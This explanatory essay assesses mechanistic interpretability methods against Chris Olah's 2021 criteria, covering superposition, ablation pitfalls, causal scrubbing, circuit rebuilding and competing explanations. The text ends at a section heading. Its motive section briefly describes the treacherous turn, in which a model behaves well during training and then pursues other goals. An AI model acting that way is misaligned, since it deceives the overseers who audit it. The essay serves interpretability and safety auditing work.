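# How to judge a mechanistic interpretability method: coverage, built-in assumptions and cost

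## What the criteria are and where they come from

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained neural network's parameters into algorithms that a person can understand. It grew out of close study of image classifiers around 2020, and much of the work since has been on language models. Researchers have produced many methods, which differ in what they treat as a network's parts, how much of the network they cover and what resources they need to run. In October 2021 Chris Olah, who had worked on the image classifiers at OpenAI, set down six requirements for such methods in a call for research proposals. The requirements fit on half a page, but applying them involves understanding a few technical notions and the qualifications that change what a method must do to meet several of them.

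### Parameters, activations and the missing source code

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input, such as a picture, is a list of numbers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The units that hold the results are called neurons. Most of the network's parameters are weights. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the neurons hold while the network processes a particular input, so they change from picture to picture.

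A programmer starts from a goal and writes source code, which a compiler turns into a binary. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah explained that training goes straight from the objective to the parameters, without producing anything like source code. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call it a strange paradox that researchers have every weight to arbitrary precision, can repeat any experiment exactly and can change any number at will, yet still do not understand the system. They compare this position to that of a biologist who knew every reaction in every cell of a body.

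A neural network usually has too many possible inputs for anyone to learn what it does by trying them all. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels can take 2^100 forms, or about 10^30, while a layer that connects those hundred pixels to a hundred neurons has only 10,000 weights. Olah's June 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, uses this difference to argue for reading the parameters. People who reverse-engineer an operating system read its code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. In Olah's analogy, the parameters are the program's binary, the architecture is the processor that runs it, and the activations are its memory. The largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions of parameters, and Olah expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated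 program.

The motive for this work is safety. In *Interpretability*, published by Bergal and Beckstead (2021), Olah sorts the possible safety failures of a network into known and unknown ones. Developers can foresee known problems or see them in the model's behaviour, so tests catch them and human feedback can, with luck, train them away. He finds much less of a plan for problems that nobody thought to test for. A model may behave well on anything that resembles its training data and fail elsewhere. In the extreme case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn, it behaves well on purpose during training and pursues different goals afterwards. Software engineers' main defence against unforeseen faults is reading the code. Olah compares a network's parameters to assembly instructions, the low-level commands that a processor executes. He hopes that if auditors could translate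 the parameters into readable algorithms, they would catch unforeseen problems the way code reviewers do.

His evidence that this can work was modest. An analysis of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, found neurons related to religion, mental health, disability, pregnancy and parental status, among others, when most research on bias looked at race and gender. One neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Researchers thus found things they had not looked for, but a bias is much easier to detect than a model that hides its aims.

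### Features, circuits and the neuron that means three things

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a wheel. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted mix of the neurons in a layer. In the simplest case the mix contains one neuron, which fires when, for example, a wheel is present. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out one identifiable computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give an example from InceptionV1, an image classifier they spent thousands of hours studying. One of its neurons detects cars. That neuron's incoming weights are positive for windows at the top of the image patch and wheels at the bottom, so a person can read the rule for detecting a car from the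 weights.

The definition of "feature" is not settled. Defining a feature as a property that people can put into words rules out features that people don't understand. But if any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah preferred to define features as the independent units into which a representation breaks down, or as whatever would have its own neuron if the network had enough neurons. Olah admitted that the first definition was fuzzy.

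In an example from Olah's 2021 text, an auditor is checking a network for bias. If she finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, she can fairly conclude that the network is biased. But if she finds that a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, and that several other neurons have similarly overlapping meanings, she is unsure what to make of it. Olah ends the example there. She is unsure because one weight now covers nine possible links between meanings, and she cannot tell whether the link from "female" to "nurse" matters or is only a side effect of the link from "wheel" to "car".

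Neurons like these, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

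The leading explanation for why a network mixes wheels with trees is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A space of a hundred dimensions has room for only a hundred directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. In InceptionV1, the layer after the one with the clean car neuron spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same patch of a picture, so later layers can still separate them. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition deliberately by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but stored more than two when the features were rare.

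*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. Its two features, here called "wheel" and "tree", are each present independently with probability p, and the network must store both in a single number h. It sets h to 1 for a wheel alone, −1 for a tree alone, and 0 for neither. One ReLU can then read a positive h as a wheel, and another can read a negative h as a tree. The scheme fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p², because they cancel to 0 and the picture looks empty. The expected total squared error is therefore 2p², or 0.0002 if each feature appears in one picture in a hundred. A network that reserves h for wheels and never reports a tree has an error of p, or 0.01, which is fifty times as large. Sharing h gives the lower error whenever p is below one half.

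In the same example, a purely linear readout of h can explain at most half of the variance in either feature, however rare the two features are. An investigator who gets a poor score from a linear readout therefore can't conclude that the network does not represent trees, because the readout may have been too weak to detect them.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though people often treat them as proof. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent two features at right angles, with one feature per neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features still do not overlap, and rotating them back restores one feature per neuron. Shi and colleagues list other possible causes of polysemantic neurons and note that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

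Researchers usually test whether a part matters by ablation, which means removing the part or replacing its value with a neutral one and checking whether the output changes. Ablating the "wheel/female/tree" neuron might well disturb the network's handling of cars, nurses and waterfalls all at once. That would show that the neuron affects the output, but not which of its meanings is responsible. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, with being able to read the feature from the activations near the bottom. Ablation supports a claim at the fifth level, that the network uses the feature in the way the researcher claims. At the sixth level, the account must also predict the results of changes it was not fitted to.

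### The list of October 2021

Olah wrote his text for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. It was part of a wider call on AI alignment, in which Beckstead and Bergal invited proposals for up to $1 million over up to two years, due in January 2022. Olah was telling applicants which projects deserved a grant, so he used words such as "prefer" and "plausible", which suit that purpose better than they would suit a scientific standard. He asked for the following, in close paraphrase.

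1. Research should map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand. Predicting what a model will do, without any account of how its weights do it, falls outside the call.

2. Rigorous understanding of a narrow aspect of a model is preferable to less rigorous understanding of the whole. Olah's worry was that interpretability work comes "untethered" and describes things that do not correspond to what happens in the model. Small circuits offer some protection, as he and his colleagues had argued in 2020: whoever understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when someone edits its weights, and can turn out to be wrong.

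3. Methods should be able to discover algorithms that nobody knew of or expected, and should not rest on prior assumptions about what computation a network contains. This follows from the concern with unknown safety problems. InceptionV1 had supplied a harmless example in its high-low frequency detectors, neurons that fire when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They seem to help the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds, and the researchers had not thought of such a thing before they found it.

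4. It should be possible to apply the methods to standard, widely used networks.

5. Methods should have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding of neural networks.

6. Methods should plausibly scale to complete understanding, given enough human effort. As an example of failure Olah names a cost that explodes exponentially with the size of the model or with the complexity of the computation under study.

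Later in the same text, Olah relaxes the demand for standard networks. He accepts a network engineered to be interpretable as a legitimate milestone if it performs as well as an ordinary one and is as easy to train.

Olah asks for a plausible path to full understanding and doesn't require a method to have reached any particular level of coverage, though readers tend to interpret the demand more strictly. By his account, nobody fully understood any non-trivial network in 2021. The closest was InceptionV1, about 30% reverse-engineered by neuron count, and the largest reverse-engineered circuit had roughly 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model of the day. A minimum level of coverage would have ruled out his own work and conflicted with his preference for rigour on a narrow part. Applicants instead had to argue that their method could keep going. A method that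 explains 2% of a model can therefore meet the requirement, while one that explains 60% can fail it if there is good reason to think it will never explain the rest.

The work may also be large. The phrase "with enough human effort" leaves room for armies of people, and Olah mentions that large numbers of humans and some form of automation might both prove crucial. He does exclude work that explodes as the model grows, and gives exponential growth as an example. If a method needs an hour of work per neuron, a network with a million neurons would take a million hours, or about 500 working years, which a large organisation could manage. But if every added neuron doubled the work, starting from a single hour, forty more neurons would push the total past a trillion hours. Work that rises with the cube of the model's size does not explode in this sense, but it might still make full understanding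 of a large model implausible, so a judge has to look at the actual number of hours as well as how fast it grows.

### Three meanings of "fully reverse engineered"

If a method needs a path to full understanding, it helps to define full understanding. Olah offers three definitions, and each can also apply to part of a network.

The most demanding criterion, which also seems to me the most mathematical, requires a theory of what every neuron does, or every feature if neurons are the wrong unit, and a proof by induction that the theory is right.

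The auditor assumes that the theories of all the neurons in one layer are correct and checks that the weights leading out of them produce the features hypothesized for the next layer. If she has already accepted that one neuron detects wheels and another detects windows, she only needs to look at the weights into the next neuron to confirm that it detects cars. Then she moves up a layer. Olah points out that the same procedure could verify certain safety claims. An example might be the claim that no path leads from a feature for an applicant's gender to a decision about a loan. However, real neurons match their descriptions only approximately, and small mismatches may add up over many layers.

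Another definition requires a theory that explains every parameter. Olah gives the example of the weights from a wheel detector in InceptionV1 to a car detector in the next layer, which must be positive only at the bottom because cars have their wheels there. Ideally the theory would predict parameters before anyone looked at them, or predict the effects of changing them. With such a theory, an auditor could search for unexplained weights, where an unforeseen problem would be found, and could tell in advance whether a repair would work. Olah warned that the effects of changing a parameter are often not simple, even when one understands the circuit fully. Superposition adds another difficulty, because overlapping features can acquire connections that serve no purpose and result only from the overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) came to regard these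 connections as a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model more broadly.

The remaining definition is a practical test of whether someone can reproduce the network with handwritten weights, working from the theory alone. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for the neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, and Olah thought that circuit roughly met all three definitions. Every weight in a handwritten copy has a stated reason. If an auditor runs the copy beside the original and their outputs differ, she knows that the theory is incomplete. Matching outputs are weaker evidence, because two programs can produce the same outputs by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs match, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate activations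 at each layer match too. Only explanatory faithfulness gives the auditor grounds to expect that the copy will also match the original on inputs she has not tried.

### An order for the checks

These requirements can be applied in a slightly different order from Olah's. Correctness comes first, because it is useless to know how much of a model a wrong explanation covers. It includes both the mapping from parameters to algorithms and the preference for rigour, and it requires that the explanation has survived tests it could have failed. The second criterion is the method's built-in assumptions, such as that features are sparse or that they are directions, because the method may miss whatever violates them. The third is whether the results hold on standard networks or only on toy models and models altered to make the method work.

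Coverage figures mean little until then, and each needs a unit. "30% of InceptionV1" was a share of neurons, and the same work would yield a different percentage as a share of parameters or of behaviour. Cost comes after coverage because it is an estimate of what it would take to explain the rest.

The conflicts between the requirements come last because they appear only when the separate results are compared. Testing one circuit severely leaves less effort for covering others. Assumptions can also reduce the work. In the early layers of image classifiers, many circuits are rotated or rescaled copies of one another, and Olah reports that using this symmetry can simplify them by as much as a factor of fifty. He wanted more discoveries of that kind for large models, but in the same list he asked researchers to avoid strong prior assumptions about what structure they would find.

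## Testing whether an explanation is correct

Olah's first two requirements are that an explanation be an algorithm tied to the network's parameters, and that it be rigorous, meaning that the algorithm has survived severe tests. The first is easier to check. Suppose a researcher reports that a language model represents the gender of a sentence's subject in its sixth layer. The claim may be true and useful, but it contains no steps that anyone could run on a new sentence to get an answer. The account of the car neuron in InceptionV1 does have steps, and a reader can point to the weights that carry them out. Some results fall in between, because they identify the parts that do a job but not how the weights inside them do it. In the text that Bergal and Beckstead published, Olah recommends restating other interpretability findings in terms of circuits to check whether they describe anything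 real.

Rigour is harder to judge because every test lets some false explanations through. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* observed that researchers had mostly evaluated explanations with a different method for each paper and a good deal of personal judgement. The common tests can be ranked roughly by how strict they are.

### Examples and removals

The weakest evidence is a set of plausible examples. A researcher collects the images that make a neuron fire most strongly, sees curves in all of them, and calls it a curve detector. This rules out descriptions that are plainly wrong. But the "wheel/female/tree" neuron would pass as a wheel detector if wheels excited it most, because the women and trees would rank lower. *Curve Detectors*, the companion article to *Curve Circuits*, chose curves partly because artificial ones are easy to generate. An experimenter can vary a curve's orientation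 step by step and record the neuron's response at each angle, including angles where it should be zero. This gives a much better description of when the neuron fires, but no evidence about how the network uses its output.

Some of that evidence comes from ablation, in which the researcher removes the parts that the explanation names and checks that the behaviour suffers. Redwood Research cite a study by Nanda and Lieberum of a small network that learned modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. According to their explanation, the network represents numbers as waves and relies on a few key frequencies. Setting those frequencies to zero greatly increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while setting random other frequencies to zero had no effect.

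The random frequencies are a control. Without one, the result would be much weaker evidence, since damage to almost any part of a network might hurt its performance. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a documentation page for a set of validation scripts, likewise says that without a random baseline, scores for circuits do not establish that the chosen parts are special. A simple control would be to remove 100 random sets of parts, each as large as the named set. If 30 of them do as much damage as the named set, the test gives little support to the explanation.

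Even with a good control, an explanation will pass the test if it identifies an important part but is wrong about what that part does. For example, unplugging a radio silences it, but the power cable does not select the station.

### Two parts that cancel

Ablation can also give the wrong answer about whether a part matters at all. Suppose a network computes a score by adding the outputs of two parts, A and B, to a constant of 10. If a picture contains a wheel, A contributes +3 and B −3. If it doesn't, both contribute 0. Half of all pictures contain a wheel. The table gives the score for a picture with a wheel after various changes.

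| Change | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | −3 | 10 |
| Set A to zero | 0 | −3 | 7 |
| Set B to zero | +3 | 0 | 13 |
| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Set both to their averages | +1.5 | −1.5 | 10 |
| Take both from one picture without a wheel | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Take A from a picture without a wheel, B from another picture with one | 0 | −3 | 7 |

A researcher removes A and B together, sees no change in the score, and concludes that both are irrelevant, even though removing either one alone changes the score by 3.

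The pair is irrelevant as long as A and B always fire together, because the score is then 10 for every picture. But if an unusual picture triggers A without B, the score will be 13, while an explanation that omits the pair predicts 10. This case matters especially to an auditor, because if A pushes a model towards a harmful answer and B holds it back, ablating them together will make both look safe to ignore.

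Redundant parts cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the network adds the larger of two parts' outputs to its score, and both outputs equal 3. Removing either part changes nothing, because the other still supplies the 3. The score drops by 3 only when both are removed, so a researcher who removes parts one at a time will conclude that each is irrelevant.

Single and joint ablations therefore catch different errors, and a careful test includes both. Ten parts can be removed in 1,023 combinations, which is a manageable number to test, but thirty parts have more than a billion. With that many, researchers have to sample combinations or search for the ones that count most strongly against the explanation.

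### Keeping only the named parts

The reverse experiment removes everything the explanation does not name and checks whether the behaviour remains. This detects explanations that omit something essential.

The result depends heavily on how the part is removed. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampling ablation replaces it with the part's activation on another input, picked at random. Redwood Research argue for resampling. A researcher who says that a part does not matter usually means that it carries no information relevant to the behaviour, rather than that the network would work with any value there. Later layers may still rely on the part's usual range of values.

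If a neuron's value always sits between 4 and 6, and the next layer treats it as a constant of about 5, zero ablation breaks the behaviour and makes the neuron look informative when it isn't. Mean ablation handles this neuron correctly, but it is unreliable for a neuron whose value is always either 0 or 10. The mean is 5, which the next layer has never received, so we can't predict how that layer will respond. Resampling supplies a 0 or a 10 each time and removes only the link between that value and the current input.

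The best-known circuit that researchers have tested by keeping only the named parts comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang and colleagues studied it in 2022 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". "Mary" is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Their explanation is a short algorithm that finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it, and outputs the other one. It assigns these steps to more than two dozen of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. It does not explain the MLP layers, the ordinary layers of neurons between the heads. By Olah's first requirement this is a partial success, because the explanation gives a real algorithm with named parts for its steps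 but leaves out a large share of the parameters that process the sentence.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it, to check that the circuit preserved the behaviour and included all the redundant heads with similar roles. A typical score in this kind of work compares how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" under different conditions. For example, if the preference is 4 on the original sentence and 0 on a corrupted one, and restoring the named parts' original activations brings it back to 3, those parts recover 75% of the preference.

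Later work has weakened confidence in such percentages. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, citing a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues, notes that the score depends on the method of ablation. It also depends on the choice of prompts, so a researcher who changes either one can get a different score for the same circuit without making a mistake. The page adds that the score does not establish that the parts are sufficient, or that no other set would do as well.

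The dependence on prompts also limits how general the explanation is. If the sentence mentions Mary twice as well, no name occurs only once, and the algorithm as stated doesn't produce an answer. We can't tell from a score on the standard sentences, however high, what the model does in that case.

The experiment tests only the list of parts, whichever ablation is used. It can't test the explanation of what each part does, because it leaves the named parts running exactly as they did before.

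### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test whether an explanation of a network is correct. The researcher first writes her explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. If the explanation is right and a step treats two inputs the same, swapping one for the other in the matching part should not affect the network's performance. The method makes every swap the explanation permits and measures whether the network still performs.

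In their illustration, the input is a list of three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether either test succeeded. Part C and the third number do not matter. If the input is (5, 6, 7), A's activation from another input, (8, 0, 4), should work equally well, because the first number is greater than 3 in both, so the experimenter substitutes it. She cannot take B's activation from (8, 0, 4), because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. She can take C's activation from any input. The algorithm starts from the output and works backwards through the network, choosing at random among the permitted replacements for each part. It makes all the replacements at once and repeats this over many inputs.

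Suppose that A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 6. Keeping A, B and D and ablating the rest would not reveal the mistake, because A still performs the same check. Scrubbing can reveal it. On the input (5, 0, 7), neither A nor B succeeds, so the output should be "no". Under the hypothesis, the experimenter can paste in A's activation from (8, 0, 4), where A does succeed, and the output flips to "yes".

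A common score is the percentage of loss recovered. Suppose the intact network has a loss of 1, assigning its outputs to inputs at random gives a loss of 5, and the scrubbed network has a loss of 1.4. The explanation then recovers 3.6 of the 4 points, or 90%. The score can fall below zero or rise above 100%, so it is more useful for comparing two explanations of the same behaviour than as a literal fraction.

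Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They hypothesised that two attention heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, and that a third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. They also applied the method to a two-layer language model with induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text now reads "A", these heads promote "B". For this model, they started with a broad hypothesis and made it more specific, using the score to track how much of the behaviour each version still explained.

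A broad hypothesis can score well simply because it permits few exchanges. The hypothesis that "the output depends on the whole input", for example, permits almost none, so scrubbing can hardly change the network's behavior. A good score therefore means little unless the explanation permitted many exchanges. Averages can also mislead. If scrubbing raises the loss by 0.5 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, the average stays the same even though the network behaves differently on every input. Redwood Research itself says that the method tests only whether a part groups inputs in the way the hypothesis predicts, and that this is too weak to rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

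The test can also miss the cancelling pair. When several parts assumed to be irrelevant feed into the same later part, the standard algorithm takes all their replacement values from one random input. The values of A and B therefore always come from the same picture, so their contributions still add up to zero and the hypothesis that neither matters gets a perfect score. Drawing the two values from separate pictures would expose the error, as in the last row of the table.

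Scrubbing also does not examine the weights. The hypothesis matches steps to parts but need not explain how a part computes its step, so an explanation can score very well on scrubbing and still fail Olah's first requirement.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

Rebuilding a circuit from scratch removes that gap, because every weight has to come from the theory. The standard example is still *Curve Circuits*. Ten neurons in InceptionV1 each detect curves at a particular orientation, and the circuit that produces them has about 50,000 parameters. Early neurons detect edges, the next ones assemble edges into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine those. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from neurons that detect shapes lying along its curve. The ten detectors are nearly rotated copies of one another, so an explanation of one also covers the rest.

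Olah set the weights of an artificial version of the neurons by hand, without looking at the original weights, and Cammarata extended it. They showed both sets of neurons synthetic curves and compared the responses. The handmade neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but handled colours and textures less well.

This result is strong because a vague explanation could not have produced working weights, and any error in the explanation would have to be one that synthetic curves don't reveal. The weakness with colour and texture is also informative, because it shows where the theory omits something the natural circuit does. However, the copy may still use different steps to produce the same outputs, as is possible in any test that compares only outputs.

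Later studies have both supported and complicated the account. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a very similar circuit in a vision transformer, an image model with a quite different architecture from InceptionV1. Features for colour contrast combine into a line detector, lines into a curve detector, and lines and curves into a more complex curve detector. This is good evidence that the algorithm is a natural one for networks to learn, though it doesn't confirm any detail of the InceptionV1 circuit.

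The ten neurons leave gaps between the orientations they cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and found additional curve detectors that fill in gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) replaces both descriptions with one based on a dictionary of blocks, which are small groups of directions. A single block stays active for curves of every orientation, and the position inside the block encodes the orientation. On this view, the many separate detectors are an artefact of the method that found them. The most thoroughly tested circuit in the field has therefore been described as having ten units, more than ten, and one. These descriptions broadly agree about what the network does with curves but disagree about what its parts are.

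### Checking every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a way to compare an explanation with a network at each stage as well as at the end. They treat both as programs with the same number of steps. The network's program works on long lists of numbers and the explanation's on readable symbols, so the researcher has to provide translators in both directions. The explanation then has to satisfy four conditions, which they call axioms, each on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

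1. Run the explanation from the beginning up to some step. Its symbols match the translated activations of the network at that point.
2. Feed a single step of the explanation with the network's own translated activations. The result matches the network's next activations, again after translation.
3. Run the explanation up to some step, translate its symbols back into activations, and let the rest of the network finish. The final output does not change.
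4. Replace one component of the network with the matching step of the explanation. The final output does not change.

Conditions 1 and 3 are needed because small errors in individual steps can add up. If each step fails on at most 1% of inputs, ten steps in a row might fail on as many as 10%. After a hundred steps the limit reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the well-known analysis of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues gave evidence similar to what conditions 2 and 4 require, but none for 1 and 3.

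Palumbo and colleagues ran their own checks on that network and on a new one, which they had trained on a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. The new network takes a formula such as "(x or y) and (y or not z)" and is trained to output whether any assignment of true and false makes the formula true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. They concluded that this network's first block parses the formula into clauses and its second block tests the possible assignments. They present evidence that the explanations of both networks meet the four conditions, which they regard as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

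The translators can make a wrong explanation look correct. If the network's early activations still contain the whole formula, a sufficiently powerful translator could solve the puzzle itself, making it look as if the network had already solved it. Conditions 3 and 4 protect against this to some extent, because the translated symbols have to go back into the network and the later layers have to be able to use them. They protect less against the cancelling pair, because if A and B are in the same layer and the translators drop both, the sum is still zero and all the conditions can hold.

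The proposal has the advantage of giving an error rate with a confidence interval, whereas few other results in this area include an estimate of their error. The researcher counts the test inputs on which a condition fails and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. For instance, if a condition holds on all of 1,000 random inputs, the 95% interval for its true failure rate runs from 0 to about 0.37%.

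But that interval is consistent with an explanation that fails on one input in a thousand, and it applies only to inputs like those in the test. The unknown safety problems that motivated Olah's list are likely to be rare or to arise on unfamiliar inputs, so a random sample will miss them. Taking more samples makes rare problems easier to find but doesn't help with problems that arise only on unfamiliar inputs.

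A proof can cover a whole range of inputs, including ones that nobody has tried. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees and compares it with discovery by sampling, including on a network that recognises traffic signs. In some pairs of circuits of comparable size, the sampled circuit failed when the input changed slightly, while the other had a certificate of robustness. For one pair, heatmaps of the picture regions behind each decision were consistent with this. The sampled circuit's heatmap shifted between two versions of a sign, while the certified circuit's barely changed. The paper selected these pairs for illustration, so they do not show how often sampling goes wrong, but they do show that a circuit can appear correct on the sampled inputs and fail on inputs very close to them. A certificate covers how a circuit behaves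 within a stated range of inputs, but does not show which algorithm the circuit runs.

### When several explanations pass

All these tests compare one explanation with a network. A researcher who finds an explanation that passes will usually stop looking and assume it is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and test each one.

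Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Both give the right answer in all four cases but use different intermediate results, so it makes sense to ask which one the network follows.

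Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network that compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, 45,543 in total. They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network whose activations responded to interventions exactly as an algorithm's intermediate results should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

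A circuit can have many readings because its activations can be interpreted in different ways. For example, suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 if both are 0, 1 if only one is 1, and 2 if both are 1. To read it as a logic gate, we have to decide which activations count as "true". If everything above 0.5 counts, the neuron computes "or". If only values above 1.5 count, it computes "and". Both readings fit the neuron perfectly, and a few such choices in one circuit quickly multiply the number of possible readings.

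When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the other direction rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

There are reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so two of the 85 may differ by a single harmless connection. XOR also has only four cases, so an explanation has very little behaviour to get right. A richer task should exclude more candidates, and to some extent it did. The number of explanations fell as the researchers trained networks on more logic gates at once, up to four, but did not change significantly after that. Nobody has made such a count for a language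 model, where listing all the candidates is infeasible. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different but put the burden of proof on whoever believes it, which seems fair given how the number of explanations changed with network size.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which one is correct either. In these experiments, sparsity did not single out one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They find stricter criteria more promising, such as requiring researchers to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for each part they leave out. This is close to Olah's demand for a theory that explains every parameter, and it would rule out many circuits that pass only because the test deleted the parts of the network that did not fit.

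Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its use. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which treat different quantities as basic but predict the same experimental results. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar, pragmatic position, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. The three descriptions of the curve detectors may all be acceptable in this way.

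An auditor can accept the pragmatic position if explanations that pass the same tests also agree on the predictions she relies on. These predictions concern what the network will do on inputs she has not tried, or after an edit she has not made. If two explanations agree on them, she can use whichever is easier to work with. If one predicts that removing a part will make the model safe and the other predicts that it won't, she can't yet act on either, however high both score. She can test the two predictions by removing the part and checking whether the model is safe.

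## Finding what a method assumes before it looks

Researchers need an explanation before they can test whether it is correct, and the methods they use to find explanations can produce only some kinds. If a network works in a way that a method cannot express, the method will not produce the right explanation to test. Olah's third requirement is meant to address this problem. His list rules out prior assumptions "about what computation exists in neural networks", but a later passage of the text that Bergal and Beckstead published rules out only strong assumptions about structure.

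Some assumptions are about content, meaning which algorithm the network runs. A researcher makes one if she expects a translation model to find the verb first and searches only for a verb detector. Other assumptions are about form, meaning what any algorithm in the network must look like. Common examples are that features are directions, that few of them are active at once, that a computation needs only a few dimensions (researchers call this low-rank), or that it sits in one attention head or one layer. Assumptions about form can hide the verb detector even though they have nothing to do with verbs. If the network spreads the detector over three layers, a method that examines one layer at a time may not find it.

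### Why some assumption about form is unavoidable

An explanation divides a network into parts, but the network's structure doesn't reliably show where to divide it. The activations of a layer of 128 neurons are points in a 128-dimensional space, and infinitely many sets of axes describe those points equally well, so using the neurons as axes is a choice. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a 2023 public debate, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq compared this choice to recording the transistors in a laptop and asking whether a particular one belongs to the web browser. Attention heads and layers aren't reliable divisions either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single heads do several unrelated jobs and that some representations span several layers.

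Bushnaq wanted to look for a shorter description equivalent to the network. He argued that networks often have more weights than training examples and still handle new examples well, which they could not do unless the algorithm inside were simpler than the weights. His opponent, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, replied that strong chess players memorise many endgames, and that a chess network might do the same, in which case no short description exists. Bushnaq accepted this for some parts of a network but thought that researchers could set the stored facts aside, like the contents of a hard disk, and study the rest.

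I think Bushnaq's position also contains an assumption about form, because the length of a description depends on the language used. A wave takes one term in sines but many in powers of x. A method that allowed every form would return too many interpretations to be useful. Even with only logic gates allowed, the small XOR network had tens of thousands.

So the third requirement can reasonably forbid assumptions about content. For assumptions about form, it should require only that the method's users state them and that the method's own output could show them to be wrong.

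Researchers can use the output of principal component analysis to check one of its assumptions, but not another. The technique finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most, and researchers often keep the top two or three on the assumption that the rest hardly matter. They can check this because the output includes the share of variance along each direction. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) applied the technique to groups of neurons in four small networks. In three of them, two directions covered more than 99% of the variance. In the fourth, the top four directions covered about 25% each, so anyone who had kept two would have seen that half the variance was missing. Researchers can't use the output to check the assumption that the directions are perpendicular. The technique returns perpendicular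 directions for any network, and never more of them than there are neurons, so its output cannot reveal superposition.

### A network that adds on a circle

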